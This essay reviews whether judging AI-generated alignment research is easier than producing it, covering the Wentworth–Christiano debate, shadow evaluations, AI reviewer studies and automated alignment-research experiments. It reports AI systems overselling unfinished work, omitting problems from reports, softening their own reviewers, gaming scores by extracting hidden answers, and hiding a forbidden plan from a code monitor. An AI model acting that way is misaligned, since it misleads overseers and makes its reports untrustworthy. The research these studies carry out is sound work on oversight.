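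In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth traced most of his disagreements with Christiano to this question. He wrote that if he researched a random object in his house, such as the keyboard, chair or refrigerator, he would usually find that it was bad in ways he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. In the comments, he described getting a sore neck at a desk and needing some time to trace it to the height of the screen. Buyers who don't know to look for such flaws don't reward makers for fixing them. Wentworth expected AI systems' alignment research to disappoint in the same way, and he put the chance that Christiano was basically right about verification at approximately zero. He still thought there was a significant chance of successfully handing most alignment work to AI, though he didn't expect that to usually work.

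Wentworth said that most real problems lie outside NP, because he couldn't write down a test that picks out the best refrigerator for him. Even a mathematical proof that one model was best wouldn't help, since he couldn't tell whether it made the right assumptions about what he values. A commenter replied that the difficulty has nothing to do with computing power. Computer scientists can describe a slow method for solving their hard problems, but nobody can describe any method for answering a question without a stated criterion. The commenter is right, so P and NP are a poor guide to whether research is easier or harder to check than to do. Most open-ended research questions have no answer key because they, too, lack a stated criterion.

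Christiano didn't reply, and several commenters thought Wentworth had misdescribed him. One, speaking of Christiano's view as well as their own, said both of them claim that checking is easi*er* than doing, whereas Wentworth had attacked the claim that checking is easy. The commenter argued that hidden faults in a refrigerator would count against their claim only if building a better one from scratch were easier than noticing the faults. Wentworth told another critic that delegation can fail even if most properties aren't hard to verify, because one property that nobody can check is enough if people's survival depends on it. He suggested that one such property might be whether a system's notion of "human" extends to new situations the way ours does.

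### Cheap, reliable, and reliable under pressure

By this stage they were defending and attacking different claims. "Evaluation is easier than generation" can mean any of these:

- **Checking is cheaper.** Judging a piece of work takes less time and skill than producing it.
- **Checking is reliable.** The cheap judgement is right often enough for the decision that depends on it.
- **Checking stays reliable under optimisation pressure.** The judgement is still right about work that somebody selected, or trained a system to produce, because it scores well with that judge.

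The examples of spectators and phone buyers are evidence that checking work takes less effort than doing it. Wentworth's refrigerator example is evidence that checking isn't reliable, even if it takes much less effort than building a refrigerator. A reader who accepts that checking takes little effort may wrongly assume that it is also reliable, and how wrong they are depends on how much of the work is good to begin with.

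Suppose a judge passes 90% of sound papers and 10% of flawed ones, which would be very good by the standards of peer review. If 100 of the 1,000 papers she reads are sound, she passes 90 sound papers and 90 flawed ones, so half of the papers she passes are flawed. If only 10 are sound, she passes 9 sound papers and 99 flawed ones, so about 92% of the papers she passes are flawed, even though she is as accurate as before.

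Reviewing a paper takes her much less time than writing one, but reviewing the whole pile may still be a poor use of her time. At Leike's figures of 12 hours per review and 1,000 hours per paper, she spends 12,000 hours on the pile, enough to write 12 papers herself. If the pile contains 100 sound papers, she ends up with 90 of them mixed with 90 bad ones, which may be worth the time. If it contains only 10, she ends up with 9 sound papers that she can't distinguish from 99 bad ones. In that case she would probably do better to write the 12, especially since she would know how she had reached each conclusion.

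More checking can fix this if the judges' mistakes are independent. If a second judge with the same accuracy read only the 108 papers that passed, about 8 sound papers and 10 flawed ones would remain. A third judge would leave about 7 sound papers and 1 flawed one. The two extra rounds would take roughly 1,500 hours. But if all three judges miss the same flaws, the 99 flawed papers would pass every round.

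In a discussion with Wentworth, Leike made the related point that rejecting bad alignment proposals matters much more than accepting all the good ones, because an AI system can always produce more. A very strict judge, who passed half of the sound papers and one in a thousand flawed papers, would pass 5 sound papers and about 1 flawed one from the pile that held only 10 sound ones. It is unclear whether any judge of conceptual research can be that strict. Leike thought it unlikely, though not certainly false, that unaided people could accept only good proposals. He was more hopeful about a weaker claim, that people with AI assistance can evaluate proposals better than people with the same assistance can write them.

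### What optimisation does to a judge

In the same discussion, Wentworth objected, citing Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it. He argued that training an AI system to produce alignment strategies that look promising to a reviewer also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer. He concluded that evaluation isn't easier than generation when this is the main problem.

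To illustrate, suppose an AI system writes the judge's 1,000 papers, and 100 of them are sound. Its developers train it on her verdicts, so that each kind of paper appears in the next batch of 1,000 in proportion to how many of that kind she passed in the last one. Her 10% error rate on flawed papers could arise in at least two ways. She may slip at random, so that every flawed paper has a 10% chance of passing. Or she may catch every flaw except one, such as a deception benchmark that really measures role-play, and 90 of the 900 flawed papers have that flaw. Either way, she passes 90 sound papers and 90 flawed ones from the first batch.

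| Batch | Flawed share of passed papers, if she slips at random | Flawed share of passed papers, if she always misses one flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 10% | 53% |
| 3 | 1% | 55% |
| 11 | almost 0% | 74% |

Training on her verdicts gets rid of nearly all the flawed papers if her mistakes are random. But if she has a blind spot, papers with the flaw she can't see make up a growing share of each batch, even though no one is trying to deceive her. Each round, her mistakes remove a tenth of the sound papers and none of the papers with that flaw. By the eleventh batch she passes 97% of what she reads, up from 18% at the start, so anyone who watched only the pass rate would think the research was going very well.

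Real training is more complicated than copying whatever passed, and a sensible judge would get suspicious of a 97% pass rate. But the table shows how a judge can be fairly reliable on ordinary work and useless on work optimised to please her. It also supports Leike's point that imperfect measures can be useful to optimise for a while. Even with the blind spot, the share of sound papers rises from 10% to 50% in the second batch before it starts to fall.

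Wentworth's own argument was that, of all the possible ten-page documents that look like good alignment proposals, only a small fraction are good. Another commenter gave the illustration that if 2²⁰⁰ texts look promising to a reviewer and 2¹⁰⁰ of them are correct, only one promising text in 2¹⁰⁰ is correct. Christiano objected that the same count applies to documents written by people, yet most persuasive human work isn't worthless. Wentworth replied that people can examine their own reasoning and trust it, whereas an AI system's reasoning may be so unlike ours that a fake explanation is easier to produce than a true one.

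The count certainly isn't the probability that a given proposal is bad, because neither people nor AI systems pick documents at random from those that look good. Christiano also objected that the judge's skill makes no difference to the argument until she is almost perfect, which he found obviously wrong. Wentworth agreed that this was the crux of their disagreement.

Christiano thought the answer depends on how long the evaluation takes. When judges look briefly, fooling them is obviously easier than doing good work. But he thought that doing good work rapidly becomes the easier way to pass when judges look for a long time and well-informed critics point out holes, though how rapidly depends on the kind of work. In the table's terms, long evaluation with good critics helps to the extent that it removes blind spots, but it doesn't remove those the critics share.

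He also thought that Wentworth's objection is stronger in some fields than in others. In mathematics, physics and computer science, recognising good work is much easier than producing it, even where nobody has stated the problem formally. In fields where everything depends on complicated judgements, it is only a little easier. He placed alignment somewhere in the middle, with large differences between its branches. Wentworth thought the pattern arose because evaluation is easy where a field has found precise and robust definitions of the things it studies, which alignment hasn't done yet. Christiano disagreed, because recognising a good definition is also easier than inventing one.

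Both could be right about that, since a field may be able to recognise a good definition of deception but have to judge papers for years before anyone proposes one. Until then, an AI system trained on experts' verdicts on those papers will learn to satisfy whichever view of deception the experts hold.

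## How well do people and AI reviewers judge research done by AI?

When Wentworth and Christiano began their argument, neither could point to a research project that an AI system had carried out alone, so they used examples such as refrigerators and piles of sand. Researchers can now test more directly whether judging research is easier than doing it. Kong and colleagues list one system that writes a complete paper for about $15 and another that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. They conclude that AI systems can often produce plausible research faster than they can show it is correct.

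To judge research done by AI, developers have tried using experts who have already worked on the same question, conference reviewers who don't know that an AI system wrote the paper, and other AI systems.

### Grading answers to one's own question

Kirgis and colleagues took finished papers that were not yet public, gave each paper's central question to an AI agent, and asked the original authors to grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer because nobody has published it, and the graders are well informed because they have already spent months on the problem.

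Researchers behind two NeurIPS 2026 submissions took part. One question was whether a language model's personality can be broken down and controlled as a position in a "trait space" by changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The other was how to build an alarm for a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to go off when the model became materially less accurate on new data and stay quiet when the data had changed harmlessly.

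Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, and had six days, $3,000 of model credits, paid time on graphics processors, its own computer and access to the web. The team stepped in three times. It fixed a software bug, added the sixth day after the agents handed in drafts that they themselves rated below the bar, and asked for a more readable rewrite.

The original authors rejected both papers:

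| | Personality paper | Alarm paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Grader's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The alarm agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. He also thought the method the agent recommended instead was either an existing method or a fraction of one. The personality agent studied five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) without a principled reason for choosing them. It trained the model on text full of words typical of each trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list of such words.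 David Africa, who graded that paper, pointed out that this measure might be circular.

The agents did nearly all the engineering without help. They repaired rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled long literature reviews. Both graders were impressed, and both noticed that the agents' first ideas resembled the graders' own early approaches. But the agents dropped their ideas after small, weak tests. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credits unspent.

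These graders have an obvious bias, since they had already answered the question in their own way and knew that an AI system had written the rival answer. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how such a bias might work. In its main experiment, 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated hypotheses about the puzzles in their own recent preprints. They were more willing to adopt hypotheses that resembled their own, and rated them as more feasible and more likely to be true, but less novel. An agent that takes an unfamiliar route may therefore lose marks for it. Africa also said, in a comment he wouldn't put in a real review, that the agent's paper missed the point of his own.

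The bias probably didn't decide these two cases. A conclusion that doesn't follow from six failed attempts and a method that earlier authors have already published are faults no matter who the grader is. Bias would matter more for a borderline paper, where a grader has to weigh a sound but different approach against their own.

Kirgis and colleagues also disclose a bias, because some of the core team are known for thinking that runaway AI self-improvement is unlikely to come soon. To check that their software wasn't holding the model back, they reran the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in OpenAI's software. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days. It found a real dataset in which the data had drifted, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. But it again ran weak experiments and contributed nothing new.

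Two papers are a very small sample, and the method is hard to extend because an expert needs days to grade each paper. Still, the experts who knew the questions best had no difficulty judging these answers. This is some evidence for Leike's view that evaluation is easier than generation, although bad papers are the easiest to judge.

### AI reviewers that never accepted a draft

The agents could also get reviews from AI systems while they worked. One reviewer was a separate copy of the model that received only the finished paper and the NeurIPS review form. Three others were outside tools, called the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the CMU Paper Reviewer and refine.ink.

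The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance over about fifteen rounds of revision. The Stanford tool, the most lenient reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited its verdict in their final reports as important context, even though their other reviews were far less favourable.

The AI reviews had already identified many of the faults that the human graders later found. Africa wrote that the five traits appeared hand-picked, and the agent had also called them hand-picked in its last self-review, as well as "the friendliest possible case". Nguyen objected to the leap from a few failures to a general claim, and the agent had noted in its self-review that failing with six hand-designed statistics doesn't show that nothing would work. But the human graders treated these faults as fatal to the papers, while the AI reviews listed them among many minor complaints, and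 the agents gave all the complaints similar weight.

The agents responded to serious criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They never started again with a better design, although they had the time and money. The caveats then drew criticism too. Africa found the prose so heavily hedged that it obscured what the agent had done, and the self-review objected to a 40-line block of hedging against imaginary reviewers.

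Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI research has a "generator-verifier gap", meaning that AI systems can already recognise inadequate research but can't yet produce adequate research. If so, developers could train agents on the AI reviews, and progress could be quick, as Wei's verifier's law predicts.

They caution that both papers deserved rejection, so a good judge would have given the same verdicts as one that rejects everything. A reviewer that accepted a quarter of papers at random would also have rejected both 56% of the time. The fifteen rounds don't add much evidence, because they repeatedly assessed the same two projects. A useful test would mix in papers of similar length and format that experts consider good, such as the original authors' own, and check whether the reviewer can tell them apart.

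The AI reviewer also seems to have been too generous. It mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright, and Kirgis and colleagues think harsher scores might have led the agents to change course. Twelve of the project's collaborators had guessed beforehand how the self-reviews would compare with the human ones. Six expected them to be less critical, three expected more critical, and three thought it would depend.

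Even a reviewer that is accurate now might not stay accurate once developers train agents on its scores, as happened to the judge with one blind spot.

### What an acceptance shows

A developer can get an independent verdict on AI-written papers by submitting them to a conference without telling the reviewers who wrote them. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the company Sakana AI did this with three manuscripts by its system, the AI Scientist-v2, at a workshop of the ICLR 2025 conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Later that year the company Intology reported that a paper by its system Zochi had been accepted to the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing. People had helped to prepare that manuscript, review it internally and answer the reviewers.

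Blind review keeps reviewers from being biased by knowing that an AI wrote the paper. But reviewers often lack expertise in a paper's exact topic, and the NeurIPS experiments showed that acceptance by one committee is only modest evidence of quality, even for papers written by people.

Kirgis and colleagues also warn that a developer can submit many AI-written papers, announce the acceptances and keep quiet about the rest. Suppose that reviewers accept half of all good papers and a tenth of all poor ones, and that one in 20 of a system's papers is good. If the developer submits a single paper and reviewers accept it, the chance that it is good rises from 5% to about 21%, so it is still probably poor.

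Even if the system never writes a good paper, a developer who submits 22 of its papers has a 90% chance of at least one acceptance, and at $15 each the papers cost $330. Readers who hear only about the accepted paper learn almost nothing about whether the system can write good papers, because an acceptance was very likely either way. To interpret an acceptance, they need to know how many papers the developer submitted and how many drafts people discarded before choosing which to submit.

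One of the AI Scientist-v2 team's three workshop submissions was accepted. This result is easier to interpret than most because the number of submissions is known, but it is compatible with a long-run acceptance rate between about 1% and 91%. Workshops also usually accept papers more readily than main conferences. Kong and colleagues conclude that fully autonomous systems have not yet consistently met the standards of major venues.

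Some developers use no human reviewers. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an agent chose its own research questions and wrote five papers, which only AI reviewers judged. They gave the papers favourable or borderline ratings for a workshop, but rated them below main-conference standard and low on novelty and generality. Nobody had calibrated these reviewers against human decisions, so their ratings of the papers are only as reliable as the reviewers are in general.

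### How accurate are AI reviewers?

Researchers most often measure an AI reviewer's accuracy by how often it agrees with a conference's decisions. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), which describes the AI Scientist, reports a balanced accuracy of 69% for the system's automated reviewer, compared with 66% for people. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects, so random guessing gives 50%.

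The human figure comes from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment and can be roughly reproduced from its results. One committee accepted about 49% of the papers the other accepted and rejected about 85% of those the other rejected, which averages 67%. So the automated reviewer predicts a committee's decision about as well as a second committee would. That is a respectable result, but a committee's decisions are an unreliable standard, since a second committee would reject about half of the papers it accepted. A reviewer would score higher by sharing the committee's prejudices, and even a judge who knew every paper's true quality would lose marks whenever the committee was wrong.

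A reviewer that reads only the paper can also miss fabricated results, because a paper can be clear, well organised and seem sound even if nobody ran the experiments. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark that gives agents researchers' follow-up questions to their own published papers, cites Chen and colleagues' finding that about 80% of their coding-agent tasks contained fabricated or invalidated results. Reviewers need the code and logs to judge such work properly.

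Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, avoided the problem of comparing verdicts by judging each criticism separately. They took 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, along with the human referees' reviews of the original manuscripts. Three AI systems reviewed the same manuscripts and could also read the supplementary files and code. Then 45 scientists from the relevant fields spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms on whether each was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

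| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Weakest human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often important. On the combined measure, only GPT-5.2 beat the best human by a statistically significant margin. Part of that lead may come from a rule that limited each AI reviewer to five criticisms, while human reviews contained nearly nine on average. A reviewer with a limit can leave out its weakest points, although Kim and colleagues consider the limit a stricter test for the AI systems.

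About a quarter of the AI systems' criticisms had no counterpart in the human reviews, and 82% of these were correct, so AI reviewers can find real problems that people overlook. But they also repeat one another. Kim and colleagues paired each criticism by one reviewer with each criticism by another, and used an AI system to identify the pairs that made the same point. These were 21% of the pairs when both reviewers were AI systems, and 3% when both were human. Shorter lists of major points will coincide more often, which explains some of the difference. The rest suggests that a panel of AI reviewers would not give the independent opinions that make averaging useful. Three AI reviewers together covered 83% of the parts of a paper that people had criticised, but only 46% of the specific criticisms.

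The raters traced most of the AI reviewers' errors to not knowing a subfield's conventions, losing track of material spread over long papers and several files, and making too much of small issues. The last weakness resembles what went wrong in the shadow evaluations, where the fatal faults were buried among minor ones.

All 82 papers had ended up in good journals, so the study can't show whether an AI reviewer would reject a bad paper. The shadow evaluations have the opposite limitation, because their AI reviewers saw only bad papers. Neither measures how well AI reviewers separate good research from bad when they see both, which is what a research programme would mostly need them to do.

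AI judges seem to be worse at assessing ideas than finished papers. Bao and colleagues asked three AI systems to rate the same hypotheses as the scientists, on the same scales. No system's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on novelty, feasibility or the probability of being true. The systems tended to give everything a fairly good mark, and asking them to use the extremes of the nine-point scale increased the spread of their marks by only about a third of a point. Other automatic measures of novelty did about as well as chance at picking the more novel of two ideas.

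These models were from 2025, and better ones have appeared since. The same study suggests that the deficit comes partly from training. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small open model on the scientists' ratings. Given two ideas, it then picked the one a scientist had rated as more novel in 69% of biology comparisons and 64% of social science ones. That is above the 61% agreement between conference reviewers, although the reviewers compared whole papers and the model compared ideas. The model learned what scientists think of an idea, but nobody tested the hypotheses, so the study can't show whether the scientists or the model were right about which were true.

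### Does help make judging easier?

Leike and Christiano both hoped that AI critics would help judges who miss faults, by turning a hard search for flaws into a series of easier checks. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model as a critic of code. On code with errors that a language model had made naturally, human judges preferred the critic's comments to those written by people 63% of the time. The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

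Debate is a more elaborate form of help, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this with questions about a long text that the debaters had read and the judges hadn't. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one.

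These experiments could measure success because they had an answer key. A programmer can run the code to check whether a reported bug exists, and the text settles what happened in the story. The experiments show that help improves judgement when the answer can be established but the judge can't see it. A judge of the deception paper, however, may have read all the material and still not know whether the benchmark measures deception.

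At ICLR 2025 the organisers ran a randomised experiment in which an AI system sent reviewers private comments on their draft reviews, for instance when a criticism was vague or seemed to misread the paper. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 27% of the reviewers who received comments changed their reviews, and that researchers who didn't know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative. It is unknown whether the reviewers also judged the papers more accurately, because nobody knew which papers were good.

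Kim and colleagues' ratings allow a partial test of Christiano's claim that people can easily confirm a flaw once someone points it out. For 27 of the papers, two scientists independently rated the same 908 criticisms, and they agreed on whether a criticism was correct 86% of the time. Because most criticisms were correct, chance alone would produce about 80% agreement, so kappa, which corrects for chance, is 0.28. Kim and colleagues prefer another chance-corrected index that falls less when nearly all the answers are in one category. It gives 0.82.

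Neither figure can serve as an answer key, because specialists who had the criticism, the supporting evidence and the manuscript in front of them still disagreed on one criticism in seven. Some of these disagreements may have been about whether the criticism was clearly worded, which the definition of "correct" also covered. But if flaws were as easy to confirm in empirical science as in code, agreement should have been much closer to complete.

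The raters found it even harder to say how much a criticism mattered. Given three options (significant, marginally significant and not significant), they chose the same one 60% of the time, for a kappa of 0.31. The agents in the shadow evaluations had the same problem. Their critic found the right faults, but this didn't help because they couldn't tell which two of its twenty complaints were fatal. Critics shift much of the difficulty from finding flaws to weighing them, and experts who review papers unaided also disagree about how much flaws matter.

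A critic can still help a reader by pointing out a flaw she would have missed, such as a circular measure. But she must then decide how serious the flaw is, and the critic doesn't give her a standard for judging the research.

### Work that looks better than it is

Judges can also become less accurate because the work they judge has changed. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer to a question about a long text or a programming problem was right. They then compared people's judgments of answers the model gave before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

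After the training, people approved of the model's answers more often, but the answers were no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about texts and 18 for programs. The model had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tend to run. Nobody had trained it to deceive, but the training rewarded approval, and misleading answers were one way to get it.

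The judges had little time and weren't specialists, so the experiment doesn't settle Christiano's claim that doing good work becomes the easier way to pass when judges look for long enough. It does show that the blind-spot problem from the table of eleven batches occurs in real training at ordinary scale.

AI judges have the same weakness. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites two experiments from the same year. Li and colleagues changed automated reviewers' scores by rewriting a paper's rhetoric without altering what it reported. Jiang and colleagues fabricated papers that automated reviewers scored highly enough for acceptance. A system that learns from such scores could therefore learn to raise them without doing better research.

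*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives the most detailed account of how this appears in everyday use. Greenblatt ran Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 unsupervised for long periods, often on hard tasks that no program could check. He reports that the models oversold their work, skipped the difficult parts and said they had finished. In his view, their ability to make their work seem good was improving faster than their ability to do it.

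In one case he asked a model to convert a program to a different way of running tasks in parallel. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed, and the model described the result as an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility. When he asked directly whether it had converted the program, it said it hadn't. He repeatedly found that a model would leave a serious problem out of its report, then name it at once if he asked whether there were any problems.

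Greenblatt also used AI reviewers, which helped with straightforward work. On harder work he found four recurring problems:

- A model that launched its own reviewer sometimes gave it instructions that led to a softer review.
- Write-ups sometimes convinced a reviewer that a model had achieved something it hadn't, occasionally even when he had told the reviewer to look for that exact kind of cheating.
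- Reviewers' ratings could be surprisingly poor guides to real progress, partly because runs that cheated achieved less and looked better.
- Reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating if nobody had told them what kind to look for.

Once, several copies of a model worked separately on improving the same score, and he asked another copy to combine their methods. One method had gotten its high score by blatant cheating, but the copy combining them didn't flag this, so he wasted time refining the combined method. When he asked, it identified the cheating immediately.

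Greenblatt attributes the models' overselling to their training, not to a plan or an attempt to sabotage his work. He thinks developers train models on tasks that are hard to check, using graders that may accept work because it looks good, and that the resulting habits carry over into use. Wen and colleagues measured this mechanism, but Greenblatt's evidence for it is much weaker. He relies mainly on his own experience with one company's models, under conditions that he says make the problem more common or more visible. He often couldn't tell a habit of overselling from a lack of ability. People had also told him that OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less.

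The shadow evaluations seem to contradict him. Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' code and the records of their runs, and found no attempt to hide or misrepresent results in the papers. The agents began with attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. Nguyen gave the paper he judged the lowest possible score but praised its honesty. Subagents (copies of the model working on parts of the project) invented or misstated results in five cases, but the main agent, which had been told to check their work, caught every one.

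Several differences could explain the disagreement. Kirgis and colleagues used a later model, explicitly told it to check its helpers, and counted only deception that would win a high score for an unsupported claim. Some of their collaborators argued that settling early on a negative result was a kind of shortcut. The agents' candour may also have made their reviewers' job easier, since a paper that lists its own weaknesses is easier to reject. If so, the AI reviewers achieved their perfect record of rejections on unusually frank papers, while Greenblatt's reviewers had the harder task of judging self-promotion.

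Greenblatt expects the problems he described to shrink. For tasks as hard for future models as his are for current ones, he sees about a 70% chance that developers will have greatly reduced the problems within a year, and about a 45% chance that they will have virtually eliminated them. He thinks something similar will very likely persist on the tasks that are hardest to check, where experts often disagree, no program can test the result, and judging may not be much easier than doing. Nobody could repeat Wen and colleagues' measurement on those tasks, because it depended on knowing which answers were wrong.

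## What do alignment experiments use in place of an answer key?

To measure how well anyone does or judges alignment research, researchers need to know which answers are right. They therefore use questions whose answers they can check, and hope the results also apply to questions they can't check. They usually pick a problem that a computer can score, have non-experts judge work that experts can mark, or ask questions already answered in research the AI system hasn't seen.

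### A strong student with a weak teacher

Jiaxin Wen, who led the 2024 experiment on misleading answers, later worked on a problem with a computable score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The teacher stands in for humans, and the student for a future AI system more capable than humans.

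In the main task, a model had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. A teacher model with half a billion parameters labelled examples, making some mistakes, and a student model with four billion parameters learned from those labels. A student that merely copies its teacher repeats the mistakes, so a good training method has to get the student to use its existing knowledge to avoid them.

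The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) ÷ (strong model trained on correct answers − teacher)

Suppose the teacher scores 60, a strong model trained on correct answers scores 90, and the student scores 81. The gap is 30 points and the student has recovered 21 of them, so the PGR is 0.7. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from the correct answers.

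Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Then nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem, sharing their findings in a forum and sending their students' answers to a server that returned a PGR. They reached 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

The comparison is biased towards the agents, because they spent more hours than two people can work in a week and the people were only tuning existing methods. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, so some of the 0.97 comes from keeping whatever happened to score well on the test. The difference is still large enough that the agents probably found better methods.

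The agents also gamed the score:

- On a set of mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the student to choose it, ignoring the teacher.
- On a set of coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. They also grouped the solutions by which model had written them, and worked out which groups were usually wrong.
- Agents retrained the same method from many random starting points, kept the luckiest result, and used it to train the next model.
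- Agents changed a single answer and resubmitted. If the score rose, the new answer was right, so they could extract the hidden answers one at a time.

Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks. Limiting submissions prevented them only when the limit was about ten for hundreds of hours of work. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, the team detected and disqualified these entries. But the tricks that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also worked on a separate set of harder problems, included to test whether methods carried over.

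They therefore used chat data for the main search, then tested the agents' two best methods on mathematics and coding. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, about twice as much as the human-tuned methods recovered in coding. The other recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher at coding.

When the team tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, in Anthropic's own training system, the result improved by half a point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic's shorter account calls this idea the agents' most effective method, but the technical report describes a method with a PGR of 0.78. The test covered only one idea and used a crude measure of the model's preferences, so it's weak evidence that the methods fail at that scale, but nobody has yet shown that they work there.

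### Ten failures with public benchmarks

Weak-to-strong supervision models a future problem, while *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used scores for problems that chatbots already have. This is the Anthropic study of ten alignment failures cited earlier as an example of ordinary feedback.

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to invent ways of retraining a small model. Each method got about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program then scored the retrained model on three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, the program calculated the fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score that the method had closed, a measure similar to PGR.

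The program combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalizes a method for neglecting any of them. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 40%, compared with 57% under an ordinary average. A method that makes no progress on one of the benchmarks scores zero.

In the first release of the paper, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported these results for the best methods:

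| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when pressured | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that comes in disguise | 67% |
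| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

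Chen and colleagues then checked whether the improvements were specific to these benchmarks. The top method for each failure also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The team used that benchmark to choose which methods to test further, so the more independent check is an audit with Petri, a tool in which an AI system invents scenarios, talks to the model for several turns and grades its behaviour. The chosen methods did better than the original model on almost every failure and conversation length. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

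One Claude model both ran the audit's conversations and graded them, and another had invented the methods. If both models tend to overlook the same problems, the audit would miss any of those problems that the methods failed to fix.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. The team implemented the ideas and scored them the same way it scored the agents' methods.

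The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. On average, the agents took 6.4 hours to get there.

The agents saw a score after every attempt, while the people never saw one. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero. Neglecting a single benchmark is enough to score zero, and someone who could have run the method once might have noticed and fixed the problem. Much of the agents' advantage may therefore come from having an answer key. If the agents also submitted one idea without any feedback, the comparison would be a better test of who has better ideas.

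The best of many attempts also looks better than it is. Suppose every method really closes 40% of the gap, but measurement error has a standard deviation of five points. The best of 150 independent attempts would score about 53% on average, while the best of four would score about 45%. The agents had roughly 150 scored methods per failure and the people about four, so the agents would appear eight points ahead even if all the methods were equally good. Chen and colleagues mention this bias and say they don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They conclude that agents can supply promising methods in numbers that people can't match, and that people can then refine them.

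They also started 30 runs from the human ideas, one idea per run, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. That suggests the agents didn't need a person's judgment about which direction to take on these problems. The agents could get a score about every half hour, so they could find out which directions were bad by trying them.

They caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark or hid a forbidden plan from the AI system that reviewed their code. None of the methods the paper reports came from cheating.

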